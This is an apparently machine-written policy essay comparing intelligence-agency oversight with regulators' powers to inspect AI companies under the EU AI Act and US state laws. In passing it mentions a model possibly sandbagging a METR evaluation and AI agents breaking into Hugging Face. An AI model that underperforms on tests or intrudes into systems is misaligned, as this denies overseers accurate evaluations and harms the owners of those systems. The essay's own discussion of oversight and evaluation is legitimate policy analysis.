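# Regulators' inspection and information-request powers as a substitute for legislative oversight of AI companies

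## What cleared overseers of secret agencies can see, and what AI companies lack

The companies that build the most capable AI models keep much from the public. Some of this is ordinary commercial secrecy, but some of it protects other people. A thief who copied a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model) could run it without the developer's safeguards, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals do the same. Some secrecy is therefore probably right, which raises the question of who outside a company should be allowed to see what it keeps secret.

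Governments have faced this problem with their own intelligence agencies, and have usually responded by letting a few outsiders see the secrets on condition that they keep them. A cleared overseer is a person or body outside an agency's chain of command whom the law allows to see its secrets in order to check its conduct. In the United States, the main ones are the two intelligence committees of Congress, one in each house, and the inspectors general, who investigate the agencies. The inspectors general fit this definition less well than the committees do, because they answer to the head of the agency as well as to Congress.

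No legislature has a standing body for AI companies comparable to the cleared overseers of secret agencies. The closest equivalent is a regulator with access powers, which are legal powers to obtain documents or answers from a company, use its models or enter its premises. One example is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Whether such a regulator can substitute for a cleared overseer depends on what cleared overseers see. They are legally entitled to see a great deal, but in practice they sometimes see much less.

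### Use inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company later releases it. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that the term covers a wide range of uses. A company may keep a model internal for a few months or for the model's whole life. Staff may use it for legal or personnel work, or have it carry out long stretches of research on its own. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to provisional internal use late in training, before the model was finished.

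The use that causes most concern is AI research itself. A company can set its best model to design, train or improve the next one, and Pistillo collects the arguments that this could sharply speed up AI progress while leaving people less able to understand, audit or control the result. This makes oversight difficult even if the more dramatic forecasts are wrong. An outside tester who first sees a model on release day may see it after it has done months of consequential work, and will never see a model that the company doesn't release. Covert operations by intelligence agencies raise much the same difficulty, and US law deals with it by requiring the government to report them without waiting to be asked.

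### What Congress must hear

Section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the President to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of the country's intelligence activities, including significant activities that the agencies anticipate, without waiting for the committees to ask. The President must also promptly report illegal intelligence activities and any corrective steps. The section expressly allows the executive to start an operation without the committees' approval, but they have a right to know in time to object. They must then rely on politics and budgets to press their objections.

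Under the same section, nothing in the Act authorizes officials to withhold information from the committees on the ground that sharing it would be an unauthorized disclosure. In return, each house must maintain procedures against leaks, which it draws up in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies as a group. Under section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, agency heads must also report significant failures and hand over any material that either committee requests, including the legal basis for what they are doing.

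However, agency heads owe all this only so far as it is "consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. If an agency cites those words to withhold information and a committee cites section 3091 to demand it, neither section designates anyone to settle the dispute.

Congress has also made it harder for agencies to hide work from overseers in controlled access programs, which cover some of their most sensitive work and are divided into closed compartments. Since 2022 an agency head has had to notify the relevant committees and the congressional leadership before setting up a new program or compartment, and a 2024 amendment also bars spending money on a new one before giving that notice. The Director must brief them on every program at least twice a year. Each agency head must also send an annual list of the compartments that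 are active and those that closed during the year, so that overseers know what there is to ask about.

The President can report covert action to fewer members of Congress. Covert action is government activity to influence conditions abroad where the government intends to hide its own role. Under section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the President must find that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The President must put the finding in writing, within 48 hours in an emergency, and normally must report it to the congressional intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may report it to only eight people: the chairs and ranking minority members of the two committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the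 majority and minority leaders of the Senate.

The President must tell the other committee members that a finding exists and describe it in general terms, and must give the eight members who can see it written reasons for the restriction. After 180 days, the President must either open the finding to every committee member or renew the reasons. The President can also skip prior notice, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The section does not define "timely".

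A restricted notice may not tell its recipients much. The Congressional Research Service (2019) cites observers who described such notices in an earlier period as oral, often cursory, and limited to the chairs and ranking members with one or two senior staff. A senator who has been told something once, orally, and has almost no staff to check it would struggle to act on it.

Congress's control of funding backs up the reporting duties. An agency may spend money only on intelligence activities that Congress has authorized, though it has some room to move funds if it gives notice. It may not spend money on an activity for which Congress has refused funds.

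### Inspectors general

Inspectors general can inspect agencies in person, whereas committees mostly read documents and hear testimony. Section 3033 of the U.S. Code, *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, covers the inspector general responsible for all the intelligence agencies. The President appoints this official with the Senate's consent, and only the President can remove them, after giving the committees detailed reasons at least 30 days in advance.

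The Inspector General may question any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors, and has direct access to all records relevant to the office's work. A record's classification or compartment alone is not a sufficient reason to withhold it. The Inspector General may also enter any place an agency occupies, with reasonable notice and in coordination with that agency's own inspector general. Staff who refuse to cooperate can lose their jobs. The Inspector General can also subpoena information held outside the federal government, and the courts will enforce those subpoenas.

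Employees and contractors can also take an "urgent concern", such as a flagrant abuse or a false statement to Congress, to the Inspector General, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the Inspector General sends it to the Director, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If it does not, the employee may still go to the committees directly, after notifying the Director and following instructions on secure contact. The law forbids reprisals against employees who complain in good faith. This route matters because people who work on a secret program know about problems that an outsider, even one with full access, would never think to ask about.

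The Inspector General still works under the Director's general supervision, and the Director may prohibit any investigation, inspection, audit or review after determining that vital national security interests require it. The Director must then send the congressional committees a statement of reasons within seven days, and the Inspector General may comment on it. The U.S. Code gives the head of the CIA a similar power over that agency's own inspector general.

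The Inspector General must also notify the committees immediately if, after trying every alternative, the office cannot obtain significant documents, and must certify twice a year whether it has had full and direct access to what it needed. An agency therefore cannot lawfully shut its inspector out without Congress hearing of it. This may be the part of the American arrangement most worth copying for AI companies, because it requires an official to report obstruction and discloses little secret information.

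### Britain and Canada

Other countries set different limits on what overseers can see. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee consists of members of both houses of Parliament, and under the Justice and Security Act 2013 it can request information from the intelligence agencies. A minister may refuse on several grounds, including a judgment that the material is sensitive and should be withheld from the committee in the interests of national security. The government that directs the agencies can therefore also withhold information from the committee that oversees them.

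In 2019 Canada set up the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which has a statutory right to any information a federal department holds, including otherwise privileged legal advice. The only exception is cabinet confidences, the records of ministers' collective deliberations. NSIRA's members are appointees, not sitting legislators, and Canada's separate committee of parliamentarians has narrower access.

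A regulator of AI companies looks much more like NSIRA than like a Senate committee. Canada's example suggests that a body with no legislators on it can see nearly everything. But only Parliament can change the law, so the body's findings have to reach it through reports.

### The Senate's study of CIA detention

The Senate intelligence committee's study of CIA detention shows how far these powers can reach and where they failed. The CIA began detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects at secret sites abroad in 2002. According to the committee chair's Senate speech, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (Feinstein, 2014), the agency briefed only the committee's chairman and vice chairman for the first four years. The other members heard about the program in September 2006, hours before President Bush disclosed it publicly. In December 2007 they learned from the *New York Times* that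 the CIA had destroyed videotapes of early interrogations. The agency's director assured them that written cables adequately recorded what was on the tapes, and offered to let them read the cables.

Under that offer, two committee staffers spent nights and weekends at the CIA over many months, reading thousands of cables. By early 2009 they had found that the interrogations and the conditions at the sites were far harsher than the CIA had described. The committee then voted 14 to 1 to review the whole program.

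The Senate Intelligence Committee wanted the CIA's documents on its detention and interrogation program delivered to the committee's own offices. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, instead proposed a secure building in northern Virginia, with CIA-supplied computers and a walled-off drive for the committee's work. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014), by an internal panel, gives some of the background. The committee had said it would subpoena unredacted documents, with true names and the locations of the secret sites, and the agency agreed to provide them, on conditions, to avoid long litigation.

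Contractors hired by the CIA then read every page several times before the Senate's cleared staff could see it. Feinstein put the total at 6.2 million pages, which arrived without an index. KTVZ, an American television station, reported that the study cost $40 million.

Twice in 2010, the CIA withdrew documents that Senate Intelligence Committee staff already had, roughly 920 by Senator Feinstein's figures. Agency personnel first denied it, then blamed information technology contractors, then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The CIA's internal panel gave a milder account, in which the agency had included 926 documents by mistake before screening them for executive privilege (the President's claim to keep certain deliberations confidential) and later returned most of them.

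Also in 2010, the staff used the search tool the CIA had provided and found drafts of an internal CIA summary of the same records. Feinstein said that this summary, the "Panetta review", acknowledged significant wrongdoing that the agency's official response to the study later disputed. CIA personnel suspected that the staff had obtained the drafts improperly, and in January 2014 they searched the committee's side of the network without asking or telling the committee. The agency's acting general counsel then sent the Justice Department a report of possible crimes by the Senate staff. Feinstein said that lawyer's name appears more than 1,600 times in the study.

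The CIA's own inspector general investigated and concluded that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's drives and that the accusation against the Senate staff had no factual basis (CIA Office of Inspector General, *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet*, 2014). The office's *Summary of Report* (2014) states that the agency's security office had run a keyword search across all the majority staff's emails on the network and read some of them. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation into either side. John Brennan, by then the CIA's director, apologized to the committee's leaders (Dilanian, *CIA director apologizes for Senate computer searches*, 2014). The internal panel Brennan had convened later disagreed with the inspector general. It called the five employees' conduct reasonable, found that five Senate emails, none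 of substance, had been improperly read, and recommended no discipline.

Feinstein was a party to this dispute, and the panel was hardly neutral. The inspector general's finding deserves the most weight, partly because it went against his own agency. But the panel's defense also points to a problem for anyone who would copy the arrangement. Its members stressed that the CIA owned the computers, monitored all activity on them, had searched the committee's side before, and had never signed a final agreement on what CIA staff could open there. If that is right, the overseers had spent years reading on computers monitored by the agency they were overseeing.

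The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved the study in December 2012 and voted in April 2014 to send its summary and findings to the President for declassification (*Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program*, 2014). A 500-page summary was published in December 2014, but the full 6,700-page report stayed classified (Feinstein, *Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*, 2014). One of the report's main conclusions was that the CIA had given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House, the Justice Department and its own inspector general (MPR News, *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program*, 2014). Overseers with some of the strongest rights of access in government had therefore been relying on false descriptions.

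The near-unanimity of 2009 did not last either. Republican members took no part in the study, KTVZ reported, and six of the seven signed a dissent saying the program had saved lives. On the day the study was released, the Senate majority leader said, according to the Congressional Record, that only the two intelligence committees could investigate the CIA. He did not mention inspectors general, who can also investigate the agency, or the newspaper that had told the committee about the tapes.

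### Six tests for a substitute

These statutes, and the detention study, suggest what to ask of any body that would do similar work on AI companies.

1. Must the company tell the overseer about important matters without waiting for a question? A request presupposes some idea of what exists, and the senators could not ask about the destruction of the tapes until a newspaper had told them of it. For an AI company the equivalent would be notice of serious incidents, and of each highly capable model when it comes into existence or into internal use.

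2. Can the overseer reach original records and working systems? The CIA's briefings described one program and its cables another. An AI company's cables are its test results, its staff's messages and its logs of what a model did. The overseer of a company may even have an advantage here, since it can run the model and test it, which no senator can do with a covert operation.

3. Can the overseer question staff and enter the premises? An inspector general can do both, and employees can bring complaints with legal protection. Presence alone is not enough, as the Senate staff found in Virginia. It also matters who controls the room and the computers in it.

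4. Does the overseer's reach extend to work that is unfinished, or that the company will never release? The intelligence committees hear of anticipated operations, and of new compartments before they open. A law whose duties began only when a product went on sale would miss much of internal deployment, and lawyers disagree about how far the existing AI laws have this gap.

5. Can the overseer keep a secret? Clearances, secure rooms and procedures against leaks are what Congress offers in exchange for access. A regulator without them would hand companies a respectable reason to refuse. If it held model weights or the details of a dangerous capability, it would also be worth robbing.

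6. Can the overseer report to a legislature, and does anything then happen? Congress can cut off an agency's money. An AI company lives on its investors and customers, so pressure on it has to come from fines, limits on sales or new laws, or from a legislature willing to use its subpoenas. Even where the overseers hold the purse, consequences can be slow and slight. The public waited twelve years from the start of the CIA's program for the Senate's summary of it.

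## The view that compulsory access by a regulator is enough: the EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that the Senate's investigators lacked in Virginia. The Commission can make the developer of a general-purpose AI model (one able to perform a wide range of tasks) produce documents, and can have its own testers examine the model. It can fine a developer that refuses, and can take the model off the European market. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and uses them through its AI Office, which has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026).

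Those who think the powers are strong enough mostly say so while praising the law or urging the Commission to use it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks them among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, Uuk (2026) argues in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that deep access lets testers find dangers that testing from outside would miss. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind an open letter to the Commission, wants the Commission to use the powers "actively and early".

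None of them claims that the AI Office replaces a parliament. Article 1, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) reproduces, lists the Act's aims as improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI. The view that compulsory access is enough therefore relies on the Act for something outside its stated purpose. Its supporters could answer that the purpose matters little if the regulator can see what a cleared overseer would see and can also punish companies.

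Few other governments could make the same argument. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI models, six of them in binding law. Only two of those six, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's, require the company that built the model to evaluate it.

### From a request for documents to a recall

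The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the Act, it may ask a company for the documentation the Act obliges it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess whether it is complying. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

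The words "necessary" and "complying" limit what the Commission can ask for, so it cannot demand documents merely out of interest in a company's next project. The limit is looser for the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, because Article 55 requires their developers to assess and reduce that risk. Test results, safety plans and incident records are relevant to whether a developer has done so.

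The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Christoph had wondered in May whether the office would use requests as a routine check or save them for a crisis, and sending them this early looks more like a routine check. Informal talks with developers also continue, and the European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice.

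Article 92 also allows model evaluation, in which the regulator or its appointed experts test a model. They can do this to check compliance when the answers to an information request were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk to the EU as a whole. The second ground applies only to models in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission does not need to have asked for documents first. In both cases the AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Before asking for access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards.

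Article 92 names an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts as one likely trigger for a systemic-risk investigation. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a copy of the panel's rules, shows that at least a simple majority of members must agree. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company if the panel needs it for its own work.

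The panel can therefore start an inquiry but cannot complete one. The Commission can also act without an alert from the panel, because Article 92 introduces alerts with the words "in particular" and so does not make them a requirement. An intelligence committee has no close equivalent to the panel, whose sixty specialists follow the research and may notice that a model can do something its maker has not mentioned. They will have much less evidence to work with if the model has only been used inside the company.

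Having found a problem, the Commission can require the company to act. Article 93 covers three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting a model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it.

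The Commission must evaluate a model before it can demand safety changes under the second heading. Measures under the third heading, the harshest, require no prior evaluation, but they must still meet the general condition of being necessary and appropriate. A developer of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission may then make them binding and close the matter.

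In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer an information request or answers it misleadingly, refuses to take a required measure, or withholds access for an evaluation. Each fine is capped at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3%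 at more than €9 billion.

Christoph gives a lower ceiling for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such tier. A lower fine for refusing would give a company with something to hide a reason to pay it and keep quiet. Under Article 101, the company risks the same maximum fine for hiding a breach as for committing one. However, basing the ceiling on the preceding year's turnover favors AI companies whose revenue is growing quickly.

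### What access to a model includes

Article 92 says little about what access means. It mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), through which customers' software sends a model requests and receives its answers, "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company and the Commission could have argued for years over what that phrase covers. The Commission settled much of this in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

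Under its Article 2, the Commission may request several kinds of access, as long as the request suits the purpose of the evaluation. An API shows testers only what a customer would see. Source code shows them how the company's software works, and access to the weights lets them study the model's inner workings or retrain it to see what it can do once it no longer refuses requests. Access to the hosting infrastructure, the computers and software on which the model runs, shows the filters and monitors around it. The Commission may also ask to inspect and change the "system state" during use. Testers could then examine the model's internal activity partway through a task, alter it, and see whether the outcome changes.

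Under the regulation, the Commission's access may include every level that the company grants to its own employees, and is not limited to those levels. If a few engineers can use a version of the model without its safety filters, the Commission has good grounds to ask for the same access.

The access a company provides must also be good enough to use. The Commission's decision must set out the technical means and a time limit, and may set minimum standards for speed and capacity. The company must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Testing how well a model breaks into computers may take thousands of attempts, so a daily cap on requests could prevent the test even if no one formally refused it.

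The Commission may also require a company to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This directly addresses, though perhaps not completely, the problem Senate staff had on the CIA's computers. If the tests run on the company's own servers, the company's engineers will switch off the logs, and the Commission will have to check that they did or trust them. Running the model elsewhere would avoid this, but the Commission would then have to guard a copy of the weights.

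Outside experts may do much of the testing. The Commission can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security procedures. The company can send reasoned comments on an expert's suitability but cannot veto the choice. The Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or whose security lapses.

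In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The American intelligence committees have no comparable power to halt an operation.

### One case, from the first request to a fine

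Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion has released a model that the Act classes as having systemic risk. Security firms then report that criminals are using it to write working attack code. The company's own assessment had rated that risk as low.

The AI Office might start with a structured dialogue. If the answers don't satisfy it, the Commission sends an information request for the original results of the company's hacking tests, with a deadline of, say, four weeks. Suppose the company replies with a summary and leaves out the tests it ran without safety filters. If the omission was intentional or negligent, the company could already be fined.

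The AI Office then consults the Board, and the Commission adopts a decision requiring access to the model. The Commission specifies access to the weights and an unfiltered version, sets a minimum capacity and a date, and orders the company to disable its logging of the tests. It also appoints two experts. The company objects that one of them worked for a competitor eight months earlier. The Commission must take this objection seriously but can overrule it.

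On the due date, the company provides only an ordinary customer API with a daily cap. The Commission opens proceedings for failure to provide access and sends its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's evidence without redactions, provided they don't show it to the company.

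The Commission may then impose a fine of up to €600 million. It must consider how serious the conduct was and how long it lasted, so the fine could be much lower. The company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Paying the fine would not give the testers access to the model. Article 101 refers in passing to periodic penalty payments, which build up for as long as a company refuses to comply, but Uuk pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft regulation said when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be. The adopted regulation doesn't say either. The Commission's remaining option is to restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it under Article 93, which is probably a bigger threat than the fine to a company with large sales in Europe.

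The whole process could be slow. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the nearest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. He thinks the proceedings changed the platforms' behavior anyway. In the invented case, the model would stay on sale throughout unless the Commission used its interim or market powers.

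### Industry's objections

The Commission published a draft of the regulation for comment in March 2026. CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies, responded with *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The group called the proposed access unlimited and clearly disproportionate. It argued that an API should be the preferred method and that access to a model should be a last resort. It also warned that employee-level access went far beyond similar EU laws and would put trade secrets at risk.

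Uuk's submission welcomed the same provisions. His best evidence comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. After a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, METR said that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that the model could have deliberately underperformed. METR also said it had lacked information needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that testers who have only API access can miss the risks they are looking for.

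The text of the Act supports Uuk more than CCIA Europe. The requirement to show first that documents are insufficient applies to compliance checks, not to investigations of systemic risk, and Article 92 explicitly mentions source code. CCIA Europe has a stronger case when it asks that access match the purpose of each test, since checking whether a company's documentation is accurate would rarely require access to its model's weights.

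The argument about logs is harder to settle. Uuk fears that a company could use them to watch the Commission's tests and adjust the model's behavior to suit them. CCIA Europe replies that companies use logs to detect intruders, and that Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models from attack. Both concerns are reasonable. If logging were switched off during an evaluation, an intruder with a tester's stolen password might go unnoticed. The Commission could address both concerns by keeping its own tamper-proof log that the company could not read, but the regulation doesn't require this. CCIA Europe suggested controlled testing environments that keep logging in place.

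CCIA Europe's strongest legal objection is that the Act gives the Commission no power to order interim measures for general-purpose models, and that an implementing regulation can only fill in the Act's details. Articles 90 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and Article 101 does not list disobeying one as a ground for a fine. The Commission could perhaps reach the same result by asking a company to restrict a model under Article 93. If it issues an interim order instead, the first company to receive one will have a serious argument to take to court. CCIA Europe also objected that the draft gave companies no right to be heard before such an order, and the final text still doesn't.

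The table compares the adopted text with the draft, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and the two submissions describe it.

| Subject | March 2026 draft | Adopted regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Weights, code, infrastructure, system state and all levels granted to employees | The same, "not limited to" employee levels, but suited to the evaluation's objectives |
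| Logs of the Commission's access | Company may have to "disable and remove" them | Company may have to disable them |
| Experts' interests | No duty to declare them | Each expert must declare them |
| Company's view of an expert | No formal way to object | Reasoned comments, without a veto |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | By decision, on grounds such as misleading information |
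| Interim measures | Before proceedings open | Before proceedings open |

Industry gained mainly on procedure. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings and got three. It also got the depth of access linked to the evaluation's objectives. But when it complained that the list seemed open-ended, the Commission responded by stating explicitly that it was.

The final text kept the powers Uuk had supported and added the declarations of interest he wanted, along with a rule for dismissing compromised experts. The Commission did not accept his proposals for a 12-month ban on experts taking jobs with AI companies afterwards, explicit protection for the identity of business customers who complain about a developer, or published summaries of what its evaluations find. The text also omits the explicit right he sought to test models with and without their safety measures,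 though employee-level access would seem to cover this wherever staff can use both versions.

### How the powers do on the six tests

The AI Office is best able to check original records and working systems, because its testers can use the model itself. It is less able to check written records such as staff messages, because the company searches its own files and decides which ones answer the request. The threat of a fine should discourage omissions, but only where the Commission has some chance of noticing them.

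Companies must tell the Commission some things without being asked. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer's duty to notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the systemic-risk threshold, and Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents. These duties are narrower than the duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed", and they may not always work. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

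The Commission's power to question staff is clearly weak. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview a company's staff during investigations. But Articles 91 to 93 don't let it make anyone attend or answer, or let its officials enter a company's premises. The Commission has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The channel helps, but an American inspector general can also question people who have not come forward.

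The technical means would work as well on unfinished and unreleased models as on released ones, because a model has weights whether or not the public can use it. When the AI Office began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents, lawyers were already disputing whether the Act allows the Commission to use those means on unreleased models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

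Experts must promise confidentiality and maintain security procedures, and the Act has its own confidentiality rules. But the regulation requires no security clearance, and it leaves the Commission to judge whether an expert's precautions are good enough. CCIA Europe had wanted strict, verified requirements and a duty to delete the material when an expert's contract ends. Those requests seem reasonable when an expert has access to a leading model's weights.

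The last test is whether the overseer can report to a legislature and whether action follows. The Commission can act by itself, through fines and its control over the market, and in this respect it is stronger than any intelligence committee. But Articles 90 to 93 and 101 do not require it to tell the European Parliament what it has found. The AI Office informs the Board of the measures it takes, and the Board represents the member states' governments. Uuk warned that without published findings the Parliament would struggle to judge how well the Commission was enforcing the Act. A regulator might therefore learn nearly everything about a dangerous model and deal with it sensibly without informing the legislators who wrote the law.

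## The view that reporting duties and outside audits are enough: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois regulate many of the same companies as the EU's AI Office, but with much more limited powers. All three states require developers of the largest AI models to publish their safety plans, send the state regular summaries of certain risks and report serious accidents. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor every year. The companies do the testing and write the documents, which state officials then read.

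The laws cover frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, which have trained such a model or started to, and which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duties concern catastrophic risk. All three states define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

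- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

### Why let companies report on themselves?

Self-reporting is cheap for a regulator, which mostly needs people who can understand the reports. Testing models takes engineers, computers and a secure place to work. Self-reporting may also add little to companies' costs. Anthropic told California legislators that their bill would formalize what it and many other developers already did, according to a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*.

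This approach also leaves most secrets, such as model weights and test results, with the companies, so a state office cannot leak them. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose European arm opposed the AI Office's access powers, thought even summaries were risky. They warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the bill could make people less safe.

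All three states forbid AI companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbid large developers from misstating how fully they follow their own safety plans. Each state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

The bills' sponsors included Scott Wiener in California and, according to Palfreyman's *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* (2026), Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores in New York. Mary Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech led the sponsors in Illinois. The Illinois bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Anthropic backed the California bill. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed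 rules can.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had also asked a group of experts for advice after vetoing an earlier, tougher bill. This working group on frontier models argued that AI companies know more than anyone about what their models can do. It compared them with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. The comparison is a good argument for making companies disclose what they know, but it is also a reason not to rely only on what they choose to write.

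Few of these people seem to think reporting is enough by itself. Bailey calls it a starting point. The working group also wanted independent evaluation, and Wiener's earlier bill had included outside audits. The view that reporting and audits are enough is therefore partly a defense of what the legislatures could agree on. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes only limited claims about what it will achieve. Its stated intent is to increase transparency, and it says safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care.

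### What California receives

Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large frontier developer must publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model capable of causing a catastrophe, its safeguards, its protection of unreleased weights and its handling of risks from internal use. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and California can penalize it for violating its framework. If a company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

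Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The public learns nothing from this requirement about models that the company doesn't release.

For those models, California relies on summaries that large frontier developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services. Each summary covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, and is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

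These summaries may be the most valuable part of the law. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that companies often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face break-in were copies of a research model that the public had never used. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to test how well the agents could hack. A law that covered only released models would hardly have applied to that model.

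But SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain, and the summary need cover only assessments that the company has made. The framework must describe how the company assesses internal use, so the company could not lawfully skip assessments it had promised there, but it could choose to promise little.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The public can also file reports.

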